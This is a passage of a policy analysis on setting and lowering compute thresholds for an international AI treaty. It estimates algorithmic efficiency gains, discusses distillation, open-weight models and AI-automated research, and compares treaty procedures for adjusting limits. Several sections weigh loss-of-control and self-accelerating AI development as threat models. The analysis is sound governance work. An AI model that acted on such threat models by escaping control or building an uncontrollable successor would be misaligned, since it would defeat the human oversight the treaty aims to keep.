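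As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and did better on benchmarks. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40-fold in a year. But this estimate rests on a single pair of models, which Scher picked partly because both were very efficient for their time.

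One critic objected that a method whose results range from 2 to 30,000 can't be reliable. When Scher also included models with less certain compute estimates, such as Grok 4, the result for one score exceeded 10^16. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number. But almost every line showed compute falling faster than threefold a year, his own earlier estimate, and he thought this was good evidence that the true rate was higher than threefold.

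The critic also suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were largely responsible for the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute, so the next good model would make progress look faster than it was. Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the claim had been wrong, but still thought the change in the average was large for removing two models.

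Newer models' scores may also overstate their capability more generally, because developers increasingly train for the popular benchmarks and the questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both points as important limitations. Ho and colleagues have some evidence on the first. They compared models' estimated capability on recent benchmarks for which leading developers publish results with their capability on benchmarks that those developers ignore. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published results, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. By their formula, 0.12 units is worth about a doubling of compute. If newer models had gained all of that advantage within one year, the apparent r for that year would about double. That could turn a true r of 3 into an estimate of 6, but not into an estimate of 60.

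Many of the newer models also have reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Scher counted this as algorithmic progress, just like the transformer. The critic replied that it moves some of the compute from training to use, so training compute is no longer a good measure of what a capability requires. Scher thought that running costs were small compared with what a dangerous actor could spend, citing a paper in which AI agents developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic disagreed for the hardest tasks that models can now do, because their running costs are substantial.

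Scher's definition seems better for a compute threshold. A state that wants to stop others from developing a capability has to know whether someone can train a model with that capability below the limit, even if the model is expensive to run. The Qwen models also suggest that reasoning training explains only part of the gain. The newer model costs more to use because it writes much longer answers, but even before reasoning training, the base versions were close in ability.

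Finally, the data leave out many closed models because their developers don't publish training compute. Scher thought OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Including o1 would have made that line less steep. The critic expected such gaps to make r look too low more often than too high.

Scher and the critic ended the exchange with similar predictions. In September 2025, the model known to score 65 on the index with the least training compute was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough a year later, which means r = 20. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or r = 13, with an 80% interval for r of about 4 to 60, and added that a target like this tends to exaggerate catch-up progress. Scher's overall estimate is also 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The estimate of r = 60 comes from one way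 of averaging the data, and even Scher doesn't offer it as a best guess.

### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates hold different things fixed:

| Source | What stays fixed | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image recognition accuracy | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Science test score, cost of use | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
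| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark capability | 6 | 1–50 (across model families) |
| MIRI | Average of ten benchmarks | 16 or 57 | 2–200 (80%, around a best guess of 20) |

Much of the gap between 2.7 and 16 could be real. The 2024 study covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, just before reasoning models appeared. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning training was equivalent to roughly a tenfold reduction in compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. None of the estimates fully captures such gains, because developers publish little about the compute they use after pre-training.

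Better data probably accounts for a large part of the rest. Epoch AI compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If r were 10 throughout, the newer model's methods would have to be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text, material written by paid experts and the output of other AI models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, adds that such data probably improves benchmark scores more than general text prediction. If so, the gains from better data would show up in the newer estimates but hardly at all in the older one.

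Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the transformer with well-chosen settings, total less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He says he has no experience of training language models. His example is the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes tentatively splits this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two clearly reduce the number of operations. Together they give a factor of 40, or an r of only 1.7 over the seven years.

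Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this includes some engineering work that shouldn't count as algorithmic progress. Suppose a company buys more chips, and they run at 40% of their peak speed instead of 60% because they spend more time waiting for each other. If engineers get them back to 60%, training becomes 1.5 times faster but still takes as many FLOP as before, so a threshold in FLOP doesn't have to fall.

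#### Catching up and going first

With distillation, matching an existing model takes much less compute than reaching its capabilities first. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of BERT's training compute. The estimates normally include only the small model's compute, not the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate. Scher included them because developers who want to match an existing model will use it to train theirs if they can.

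The right approach depends on whether any model already has the reference capability. If one does, the catch-up rate is the relevant one. If none does, there is no teacher model to learn from, and Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't let anyone reach a new level of ability with the same compute. The required compute would then fall more slowly until somebody trained a model with the capability, and faster afterward. This is awkward for deterrence because the threshold would have to drop fastest just after the event it was meant to prevent, when every other developer could start learning from the new model or from what leaked out about it.

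#### Larger runs save more

In MIT FutureTech's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older type of network, at a scale of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The combined gains from everything the researchers tested give an r of about 2.2 when extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP. But Tadepalli calculates that the part of those gains that doesn't depend on scale is only a factor of 2.6 over the eleven years to 2023, or an r of 1.09.

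It would still be risky to expect a much lower r just because a treaty had stopped training runs from growing. The largest experiment used 10^18 FLOP, so the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and they didn't test better data or post-training. Epoch AI also observes that models have recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, an improvement that scale can't explain but better data could.

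#### Harder targets can look faster

The choice of target can change the answer by more than any of this, as the halving times for different levels of image recognition accuracy showed. Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate the problem using an earlier study by Hernandez and Brown, which found a halving time of 16 months (r = 1.7) for matching AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012. The savings from new methods look small when old methods can reach the target with a bit more compute, but huge when the target is so hard that old methods might need an almost unlimited amount. Erdil and Besiroglu say the rate Hernandez and Brown found could change about tenfold depending on the target.

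Language models don't follow this pattern neatly. In the bands that Ho and colleagues examined, r reached 400 around the level of Claude 2, Anthropic's model from 2023, but was only 2 at the highest levels they could measure. Each band contains only six to twelve models, so much of this variation is probably noise. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that a rate measured on general benchmarks holds for making pathogens.

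### Pooling the estimates

Since these estimates disagree, one option is to average them. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, does this to study whether AI research could become self-accelerating. He gives half the weight to the inference prices and a sixth each to the 2024 language study, the image recognition study and the part of MIT FutureTech's result that doesn't depend on scale. The weighted average is 0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale, or r = 2.5, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5.

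This suits his question, because he wants to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, but it is a poor guide for a compute threshold, which concerns training. Without the inference prices, the same average falls to 1.9. But the pool also leaves out the two highest estimates. Giving equal weight to the 2024 language study, the Rosetta Stone estimate of 6 and MIRI's median of 16 produces 6.4. The pooled result depends mostly on which studies are included, so it is less settled than it looks.

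Epoch AI instead uses judgement to estimate r for all training compute, including post-training. Its best guess is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. One of its own examples implies a lower r, between 2 and 5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and says its guess might change from day to day.

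### Would r hold if AI did the research?

All these rates come from years in which the number of researchers was growing fast. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading AI companies has been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. New ideas get harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. In his model, if effort grows at a steady rate, the relationship is simple:

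ln r = returns × growth rate of research effort

On a logarithmic scale, 2.4-fold staff growth is 0.86 and an r of 2.5 is 0.92, which implies returns of 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

If AI assistance doubled the growth rate of research effort and the returns to that effort stayed the same, r would rise from 2.5 to 6.3. If effort grew only half as fast, perhaps because companies could no longer hire at the same pace, r would fall to 1.6. The change would be larger if r started higher, because doubling the growth rate squares r, so an r of 10 would become 100.

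Efficiency gains could also accelerate themselves, because more efficient AI lets the same chips run more AI systems that do research, and these could make AI more efficient again. Tadepalli finds that this acceleration continues without extra chips or people only if returns to efficiency exceed 1 and AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck.

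Epoch AI leans towards thinking compute would limit the acceleration, but it gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in a single year once AI can do AI research. At that rate (r = 100,000), no threshold or review procedure would be of much use.

AI companies' own reports suggest that AI is taking over research work quickly. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

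None of these numbers is an estimate of r. Anthropic sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each, but it used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals. Even if we knew the exact share of work that AI had automated, we couldn't tell from that alone how much faster research is going. If AI does a quarter of the work instantly, people do the rest at their old speed, and each step has to wait for the one before, the research takes three quarters as long, which is a speed-up of 1.33 times. To learn what has happened to r, outsiders would need to know how much compute the companies now use to reach an old level of ability.

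States could look for signs of acceleration in benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months. But when the pace had not changed, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In real data, they found that capability growth became 1.95 times faster around April 2024, though this growth depends on how much compute developers use as well as on training efficiency. A treaty body could respond to a detected acceleration by asking companies for their training records, but it would be reckless for a state to respond by attacking.

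### What range could a negotiator defend?

For a capability that some model has already shown, an r between 3 and 20 seems defensible over the next year, with 10 as a reasonable single estimate. A value below 3 would leave out most of the progress since 2023 in data and post-training. Scher's best guess is 20, and his most persistent critic's forecast implies 13. For a capability that no model has shown yet, 3 to 6 fits the evidence better, because the estimates in that range either exclude distillation or predate most of it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives 3.5, which is also in this range.

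A cautious state could reasonably ask for a safety margin based on a 50- or 60-fold fall per year, but would find it much harder to defend that figure as the expected rate, or to defend using it for more than a year or so. A state that wanted thresholds to fall slowly could just as easily cite the long-run studies, and neither side could prove the other wrong with public data. Even within the range of 3- to 20-fold per year, the two ends lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of almost 7 after one year and 44 after two.

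None of these estimates directly measures a dangerous capability. Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, probably comes closest, but it is only one of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues merged into a single scale. To make a direct estimate for biological weapons, researchers would have to test how much a model helps a novice, using a series of models that reached the same result with less and less compute. Ho and colleagues required at least three models before they would fit a line. A treaty body with access to training records could fill in the compute figures that developers keep secret, but by that standard it would still have to wait for a third model with the dangerous capability before it could measure how fast the threshold should fall.

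## Should the threshold follow a fixed capability at all?

The value of r matters only if states want the threshold to keep marking the same capability. The argument for doing so is that the harm a model can cause depends on what it can do, however little it cost to train. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can do so whether its developer spent $100 million or $100,000 on training.

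Cheaper training may make the same capability more dangerous, because more people can afford it. Suppose every developer able to train such a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 5% with five developers and 63% with 100. On this view, a fixed reference capability is too lenient, because states should tolerate less capability as the number of developers grows.

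Barnett adds a reason to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, so a state that had trained a dangerous model might never be able to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe directly, if it can substantially help to develop another model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. This definition does not depend on the model's cost or on how it compares with the best models of the day.

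But a model's ability to cause a catastrophe also depends on the defences against it. A model that finds flaws in ten-year-old software is dangerous only while people still run that software. If defences improve quickly enough, states might be able to leave the threshold where it is, or even raise it.

### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, look at how much performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget f_h(i), which depends on hardware prices, and algorithms turn that budget into performance p:

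p = f_a(f_h(i))

As AI training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach existing capabilities. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for example, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given investment also buys better performance each year, and this performance effect brings new capabilities to the biggest spenders. A threshold that declines on a schedule responds only to the access effect.

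They illustrate this with a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none of them can train a model with a particular dangerous capability. As efficiency improves, the company becomes able to, then the firm, and eventually the individual. By then, the company has known about the danger for some time and has much better models, which it could use for defence. Even if performance stops improving, the company can still run far more copies than anyone else.

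The length of this head start follows from the formula for a declining schedule. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, it grows 1.39-fold a year, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 1.39r. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget then reaches the capability after:

ln(100) / ln(1.39r) years

This gives a little over three years at r = 3 and about 21 months at r = 10. But it assumes the smaller developer has to train its own model. If someone steals the leader's model, or the leader publishes its parameters, the head start ends immediately.

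The argument is also weaker between great powers. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian state could train models much closer to the frontier than an individual could. A rival with a third of the leader's compute would catch up in a year at r = 3 and in less than six months at r = 10. A deterrence threshold mainly targets rivals like this, which leave the leader the least time to prepare.

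### When the dangerous level moves

Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that better algorithms might call for a lower threshold, while a society that manages AI better might justify a higher one. A declining schedule holds capability constant, but regulators care about risk. The risk from a given capability depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders, how many malicious people want to use it, and how well institutions cope with attacks and accidents. Heim and Koessler therefore treat efficiency gains as setting only an upper limit on how fast the threshold may have to fall.

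They also expect regulators to learn more about which models are dangerous. If regulators chose a threshold as a precaution and the models above it turn out to be harmless, the threshold should rise.

One more term in the earlier formula can represent improving defences. Let a be the factor by which better defences raise the compute needed for a dangerous model each year, if algorithms stay the same. The threshold after t years is then:

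T(t) = T0 × (a/r)^t

If defences don't improve, a = 1 and the threshold falls on the schedule described earlier. It stays constant if a = r and rises if a is larger than r. With r = 10 and a = 3, it falls by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

Defenders would have to do a lot if the threshold stayed constant. OpenAI used very roughly 100 times as much training compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. At r = 10, a constant threshold would allow an improvement equivalent to that increase in compute every two years, and society would have to make each one harmless in time.

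r is not strictly an upper limit, because a can also be less than 1, and the threshold would then have to fall faster than r. Heim and Koessler say that malicious actors may become more numerous or more willing to use AI, and a society that depends on AI for more of its essential services might be easier to harm. Pistillo and colleagues make a related point about "effective compute", which would adjust for better algorithms automatically by expressing a threshold in, say, 2023-level FLOP. It would still miss changes in the risk itself, such as new protective measures.

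These papers support the idea that *a* matters, but they don't estimate it. They also aren't independent, since Lennart Heim co-wrote all four. The value of *a* probably varies so much between dangers that an average would mean little.

### How well defences work against different dangers

The case for a constant or rising threshold is strongest for software. Once a vendor has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, an attacker gains nothing by later finding the same flaw with a weaker model. If developers gave defenders first access to leading models, defenders could search important code for flaws before attackers had comparable models. Pilz and colleagues warn that automated defences may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which brings other risks. Many owners of old industrial equipment are also slow to install fixes, or can't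 install them at all. A head start of two years might be enough for most systems, but a few months probably wouldn't be.

Biological weapons are much harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If a cure exists, people still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. More promising defences would make the knowledge harder to use, for example by controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

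But such controls may raise the dangerous level only once, while algorithmic progress every year lowers the compute needed to reach it. Suppose screening DNA orders forces an attacker to use a model that takes ten times more compute to train. Algorithmic progress would cancel that increase in one year at r = 10 and in about two years at r = 3. So the threshold can start higher, but it still has to fall.

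Some biological models take too little compute to train for any reasonable threshold to cover them. DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed would perform that many operations in three days.

Loss of control is the clearest case for a fixed reference capability. The first developer to train an uncontrollable model gets no useful head start, because it can't safely use that model for defence. Pilz and colleagues add that careful developers may slow down to work on safety, which lets others catch up. Even if the leaders recognise the danger and refuse to deploy such a model, better algorithms will eventually let someone less careful build one. A coordinated pause probably works only while few developers can train such a model. The same reasoning applies to models that can automate AI research,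 since a developer could use them to build an uncontrollable successor.

Research might show how to keep such models under control, which would be a good reason to allow more training. But the new methods would protect people only if developers used them, so exempting developers who can show that they do would be safer than raising the threshold for everyone.

The threat of sabotage in MAIM is also meant to stop a state from dominating its rivals, a danger that depends on how far its models are ahead of theirs. A model that would have given one state an overwhelming advantage in 2023 gives it none once both sides have something better. A threshold against dominance should therefore rise with the leading models. Heim and Koessler describe how a threshold could move automatically if it were tied to the largest training run so far or set at a tenth of that run's compute. Rival states might instead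 agree that neither will use more than three times the compute of the largest run that either has declared.

States can set a relative threshold without knowing r. As long as both sides have similar algorithms, efficiency gains help them equally and only the ratio of their compute matters. But a state with much better secret algorithms could gain a decisive lead without crossing the threshold. More seriously, two states could keep pace with each other until they build a model that neither can control. Preventing dominance and preventing loss of control therefore require thresholds that move in opposite directions.

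### More developers above the threshold

Even without better defences, regulators have a reason to raise thresholds, since they could struggle to check all the models that exceed them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 about 165 models will have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It projects that about 81 will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the US AI Diffusion Rule, an export control from January 2025. Most of the models might be far behind the frontier by then. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

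The AI Act can support a rising threshold. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, so the threshold would have to rise as the frontier advances.

*Certified Safe*, whose licensing scheme would start at 10^26 FLOP, says a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous models, but raise it to keep the workload manageable. Training a model with the capabilities expected at the threshold cost more than $150 million in 2024. The paper cites a projection that this cost will fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. Since one data-centre chip costs about $30,000, it concludes that a regulator that didn't raise its threshold would end up regulating anyone with a few chips.

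That conclusion depends on treating the price of a capability as the price of computation. The price of a capability is projected to fall about 3.5-fold a year because algorithms are improving and chips are getting cheaper. Only the cheaper chips lower the cost of crossing a constant threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the price of computation halves every 2.1 years, 10^26 FLOP would still cost about $40 million in 2028, far more than someone with a few chips could afford. The $1 million project would use much less than 10^26 FLOP, so a regulator could cover it only by lowering the threshold. A constant threshold covers more large developers each year, but small developers become a problem mainly if the threshold declines.

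Heim and Koessler say more clearly that a regulator accepts more risk when it raises its threshold to save work. *Certified Safe* suggests using tiers to avoid this trade-off, with simple reporting at a low threshold and a full licence at a higher one. States could similarly ask questions about training runs above the lower threshold and reserve threats for those above the higher one. This would reduce the harm from false alarms, but states would still have to decide whether the higher threshold should fall.

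### Models that anyone can download

The AI Diffusion Rule included a threshold designed to rise. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. It restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. By the usual account, it exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. This makes sense for an export control, since there is little point in withholding a model from a rival who can download a better one.

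Tying a deterrence threshold to open-weight models would be much riskier. The developer of the strongest open-weight model would effectively set the threshold for everyone, and a state could release a model to loosen the limit on its own training. If the released model were dangerous, the rule would then permit more models like it.

Ignoring open-weight models doesn't work well either. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind closed ones. Suppose states ban training any model as capable as the best closed model of a year ago. On that estimate, people would already have been able to download such a model for about eight months, so the ban would stop them from building something they could already have. The short lag also weakens the case for a constant threshold, because defenders would have about four months to prepare instead of two or three years.

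A good reply to part of this objection is that people can train a released model further, and a ban on new training could stop them from making it more dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that open-weight models may warrant a lower threshold for at least some requirements, because other people can extend them and nobody can recall them. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. If OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, gained that much, it would match a model trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is probably too high, since OpenAI had already made many such improvements before releasing the model.

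Extending a model can also take little compute. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the original compute, which for gpt-oss-120B would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is half the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty. The 16 H100s that MIRI would let anyone keep unmonitored could complete this fine-tuning in three months at 40% of their peak speed.

A treaty therefore has to specify how it counts training that starts from an existing model. If it adds the original compute to the new, any fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120B will exceed MIRI's general limit of 10^24 FLOP, even if it takes a few minutes. If it counts only the new compute, every developer can start with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of uncounted training. California's SB 1047 would have treated a large model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's separate limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is 300 times stricter.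 Some limit on post-training seems necessary, and for people who start from a released model it matters more than the limit on pre-training.

The reply works only while the released models are not yet dangerous. Barnett would let people keep running existing models because they are not yet dangerous, but considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Barnett's definition of such a model includes one that is harmless as released but could be modified to become dangerous. After such a release, states would have to monitor the chips that run AI models as well as those that train them, and lowering the training threshold would no longer contain the danger.

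### Which dangers call for a falling threshold?

The case for a declining threshold is strong for loss of control and for AI that can automate its own development. It is also strong for biological weapons, except where a specialised model needs too little compute for any threshold to catch it. A constant or rising threshold could be right for cyberattacks if defenders get early access to the best models and install fixes quickly. For dominance, the threshold should follow the other side's training runs.

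A single threshold for all these dangers would still have to follow whichever one needs the least compute. Suppose dangerous hacking takes 10^25 FLOP today and defences improve just fast enough to keep it there, while an uncontrollable model would take 10^27. A constant threshold of 10^25 would be right for two years at r = 10, and for a little over four at r = 3. After that, the uncontrollable model would need less compute than the threshold allows, so the threshold would have to start falling however good the defences against hacking had become.

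## Who would set the rate, and by what procedure?

Suppose two governments agree to start at 10^26 FLOP and divide the threshold by r every year, but one wants r = 3 and the other wants r = 10. Both figures fit the public evidence. After three years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 37. At r = 3, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a developer could still train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. At r = 10, it would be 10^23 FLOP, which is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

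A compromise could set r at about 5.5, the midpoint between 3 and 10 on a logarithmic scale. After three years, the threshold would still be about six times too high if r is really 10, or six times too low if it is really 3. So a lot depends on who chooses r, and on what happens when they can't agree.

### Who gains from each figure

A state with more chips than its rivals would normally prefer a slow fall, because a high threshold lets it use them. A threshold that applies equally to everyone cancels an advantage in chips but not one in algorithms. This suggests that the United States would argue for a rate of 3 and China for a rate of 10. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The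 gap in models seems much smaller. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

But the state with the best models when the treaty starts could also gain from a fast fall. MIRI's draft treaty would let everyone keep using existing models, so that state would keep its lead, and a fast fall would stop its rivals from training models as good. A government might therefore argue for a low r while its companies are still training their next models and for a high r once they have finished.

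Other groups would have their own reasons to want the threshold to fall slowly or quickly, none of which affect the value of r. Intelligence agencies might prefer a slow fall because smaller training runs are harder to find. Universities that don't want the threshold to reach them would also prefer a slow fall, while officials who worry most about losing control of AI would want a fast one.

### Measuring r with secret data

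Better measurements could narrow the dispute, but the people who could provide them have reasons not to. To measure r directly, analysts would need the code and training data behind both old and new models, which companies treat as trade secrets and governments may treat as military secrets. A company that disclosed a way to reach some capability with a fifth of the usual compute would show its competitors that this is possible and lower the threshold for its own next model. The evidence developers volunteer will therefore probably make r look too low.

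Scher and colleagues would deal with part of this problem by making disclosure compulsory. Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to report all its training code, all its training data and an estimate of the compute to the treaty's technical body. The body's staff could examine this material under supervision, with a log of what they looked at, but couldn't take away data or storage devices. They could also test the finished models, though no government would get access to another country's models without the owner's permission. The body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China to help them verify compliance. If that information described the training methods in any detail, sharing it would help to spread the progress the body was measuring.

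Another difficulty, which the draft doesn't address, is that the technical body could measure r well only among developers who obeyed the rules, the group it had least reason to worry about. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so these developers would use much the same methods every year. Their models would show little progress even if a secret project elsewhere was making a lot. To measure r for everyone else, the body would have to depend on whistleblowers and on national intelligence agencies, which would also be serving their own governments' interests.

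Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits partly because numbers avoid disputes over the meaning of words. One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Although the limit stayed the same, the two countries argued for years about how to estimate the size of a test from seismic waves, and the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure tests.

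### A rate written into the treaty

The simplest procedure is to write the formula T0 / r^t into the treaty. The threshold then falls every day without further decisions, and developers know years ahead what they will be allowed to do. States would bargain over r only once, before signing, and each would ratify the whole schedule, which gives the formula a stronger claim to legitimacy than any alternative.

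One objection to fixing the rate in the agreement is that states would have to choose it when they know least about it. Correcting it later would require an amendment, and a state that benefited from the mistake could refuse to agree to one.

Even so, a formula has the advantage of lowering the threshold during a deadlock. Suppose r is really 10 and two governments spend three years failing to agree on a new number. A fixed threshold would end up 1,000 times too high, while one that fell threefold a year by default would be 37 times too high. A formula could also lower the threshold too fast. If the treaty specified r = 10 and the true value was 3, the threshold would be 37 times too low after three years, and developers who wanted it raised would depend on the goodwill of a rival state.

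### A conference every year

Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would leave the decision to meetings of its members. Under Article III, they would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least yearly after that, to review the level above which AI development is banned. Article X adds that the yearly meetings will also discuss changes to the lower, regulated level. Under Article VI, the parties would also negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would take over adjusting both levels. The agency could lift the ban altogether if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

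The draft has no rule for how the conference would reach a decision, and no clause on whether a new threshold would bind a state that disagreed. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise. Without such a provision, some members might therefore be subject to the new threshold while others were still subject to the old one.

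The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how to avoid this. Its members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The adjustment then binds every member without ratification, including any that voted against it. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment that members must ratify.

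Governments have used this procedure to tighten limits on the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of these chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end it completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. An AI treaty could adopt a similar rule, under which states ratify the method once and then accept whatever numbers it produces.

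A procedure like the Montreal Protocol's would be slow, though, normally taking at least a year. The secretariat has to circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting, and the adjustment normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice of it. CFCs were also easier to agree on, since governments could count how much their factories produced and industry was finding substitutes. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting a limit on its most important technology after losing a vote.

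### The thirty-day clause

MIRI's draft is much faster. Its main institutions are an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, and the technical body, led by a Director-General. The technical body can change the thresholds in the ordinary way, but either member of the Council can veto the change. Urgent changes follow a different route:

1. The Director-General concludes that waiting would pose a security risk, and changes the threshold immediately.
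2. The new threshold applies for thirty days.
3. After that it remains in force only if the Executive Council approves it, which takes the agreement of both the United States and China.
4. If either refuses, the change lapses and the old threshold applies again.

Suppose inspectors discover a method that cuts the compute needed to train a dangerous model by a factor of five. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and one of the two governments objects. On 31 March the threshold goes back up to 10^24 FLOP. With the new method, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model that would have taken 5 × 10^24 FLOP in February.

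The clause wouldn't stop the Director-General from issuing the same change again the next day, but the government that objected could veto it again. That government couldn't dismiss the Director-General on its own, because dismissal also requires consensus. So does appointment, so the two governments would probably do some of their bargaining over r when they chose a Director-General.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its thresholds. It does protect against attempts to raise the number. But a fixed number becomes looser as training becomes more efficient, so a government that wants looser rules only has to block each reduction.

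A lapse would also change when states may use force. The draft allows them to sabotage or attack AI projects as a last resort if they have credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence in violation of the limits. It treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as such an attempt. In the example, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could justify an attack on 30 March but would no longer break the limit two days later.

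#### Where the veto matters most

The government that wanted the lower threshold could still stop individual runs. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and either side can withhold it. So even if a deadlock over the threshold returned the ban to 10^24 FLOP, that government's inspectors could refuse every run between 2 × 10^23 and 10^24.

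This protection does not apply below 10^22 FLOP, where runs need no approval. If the Director-General lowered that limit, or reduced the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster, and one government vetoed the change, inspectors would be unable to monitor the affected runs. The veto therefore matters more for the lower limit than for the ban itself, because the lower limit determines what anyone can check.

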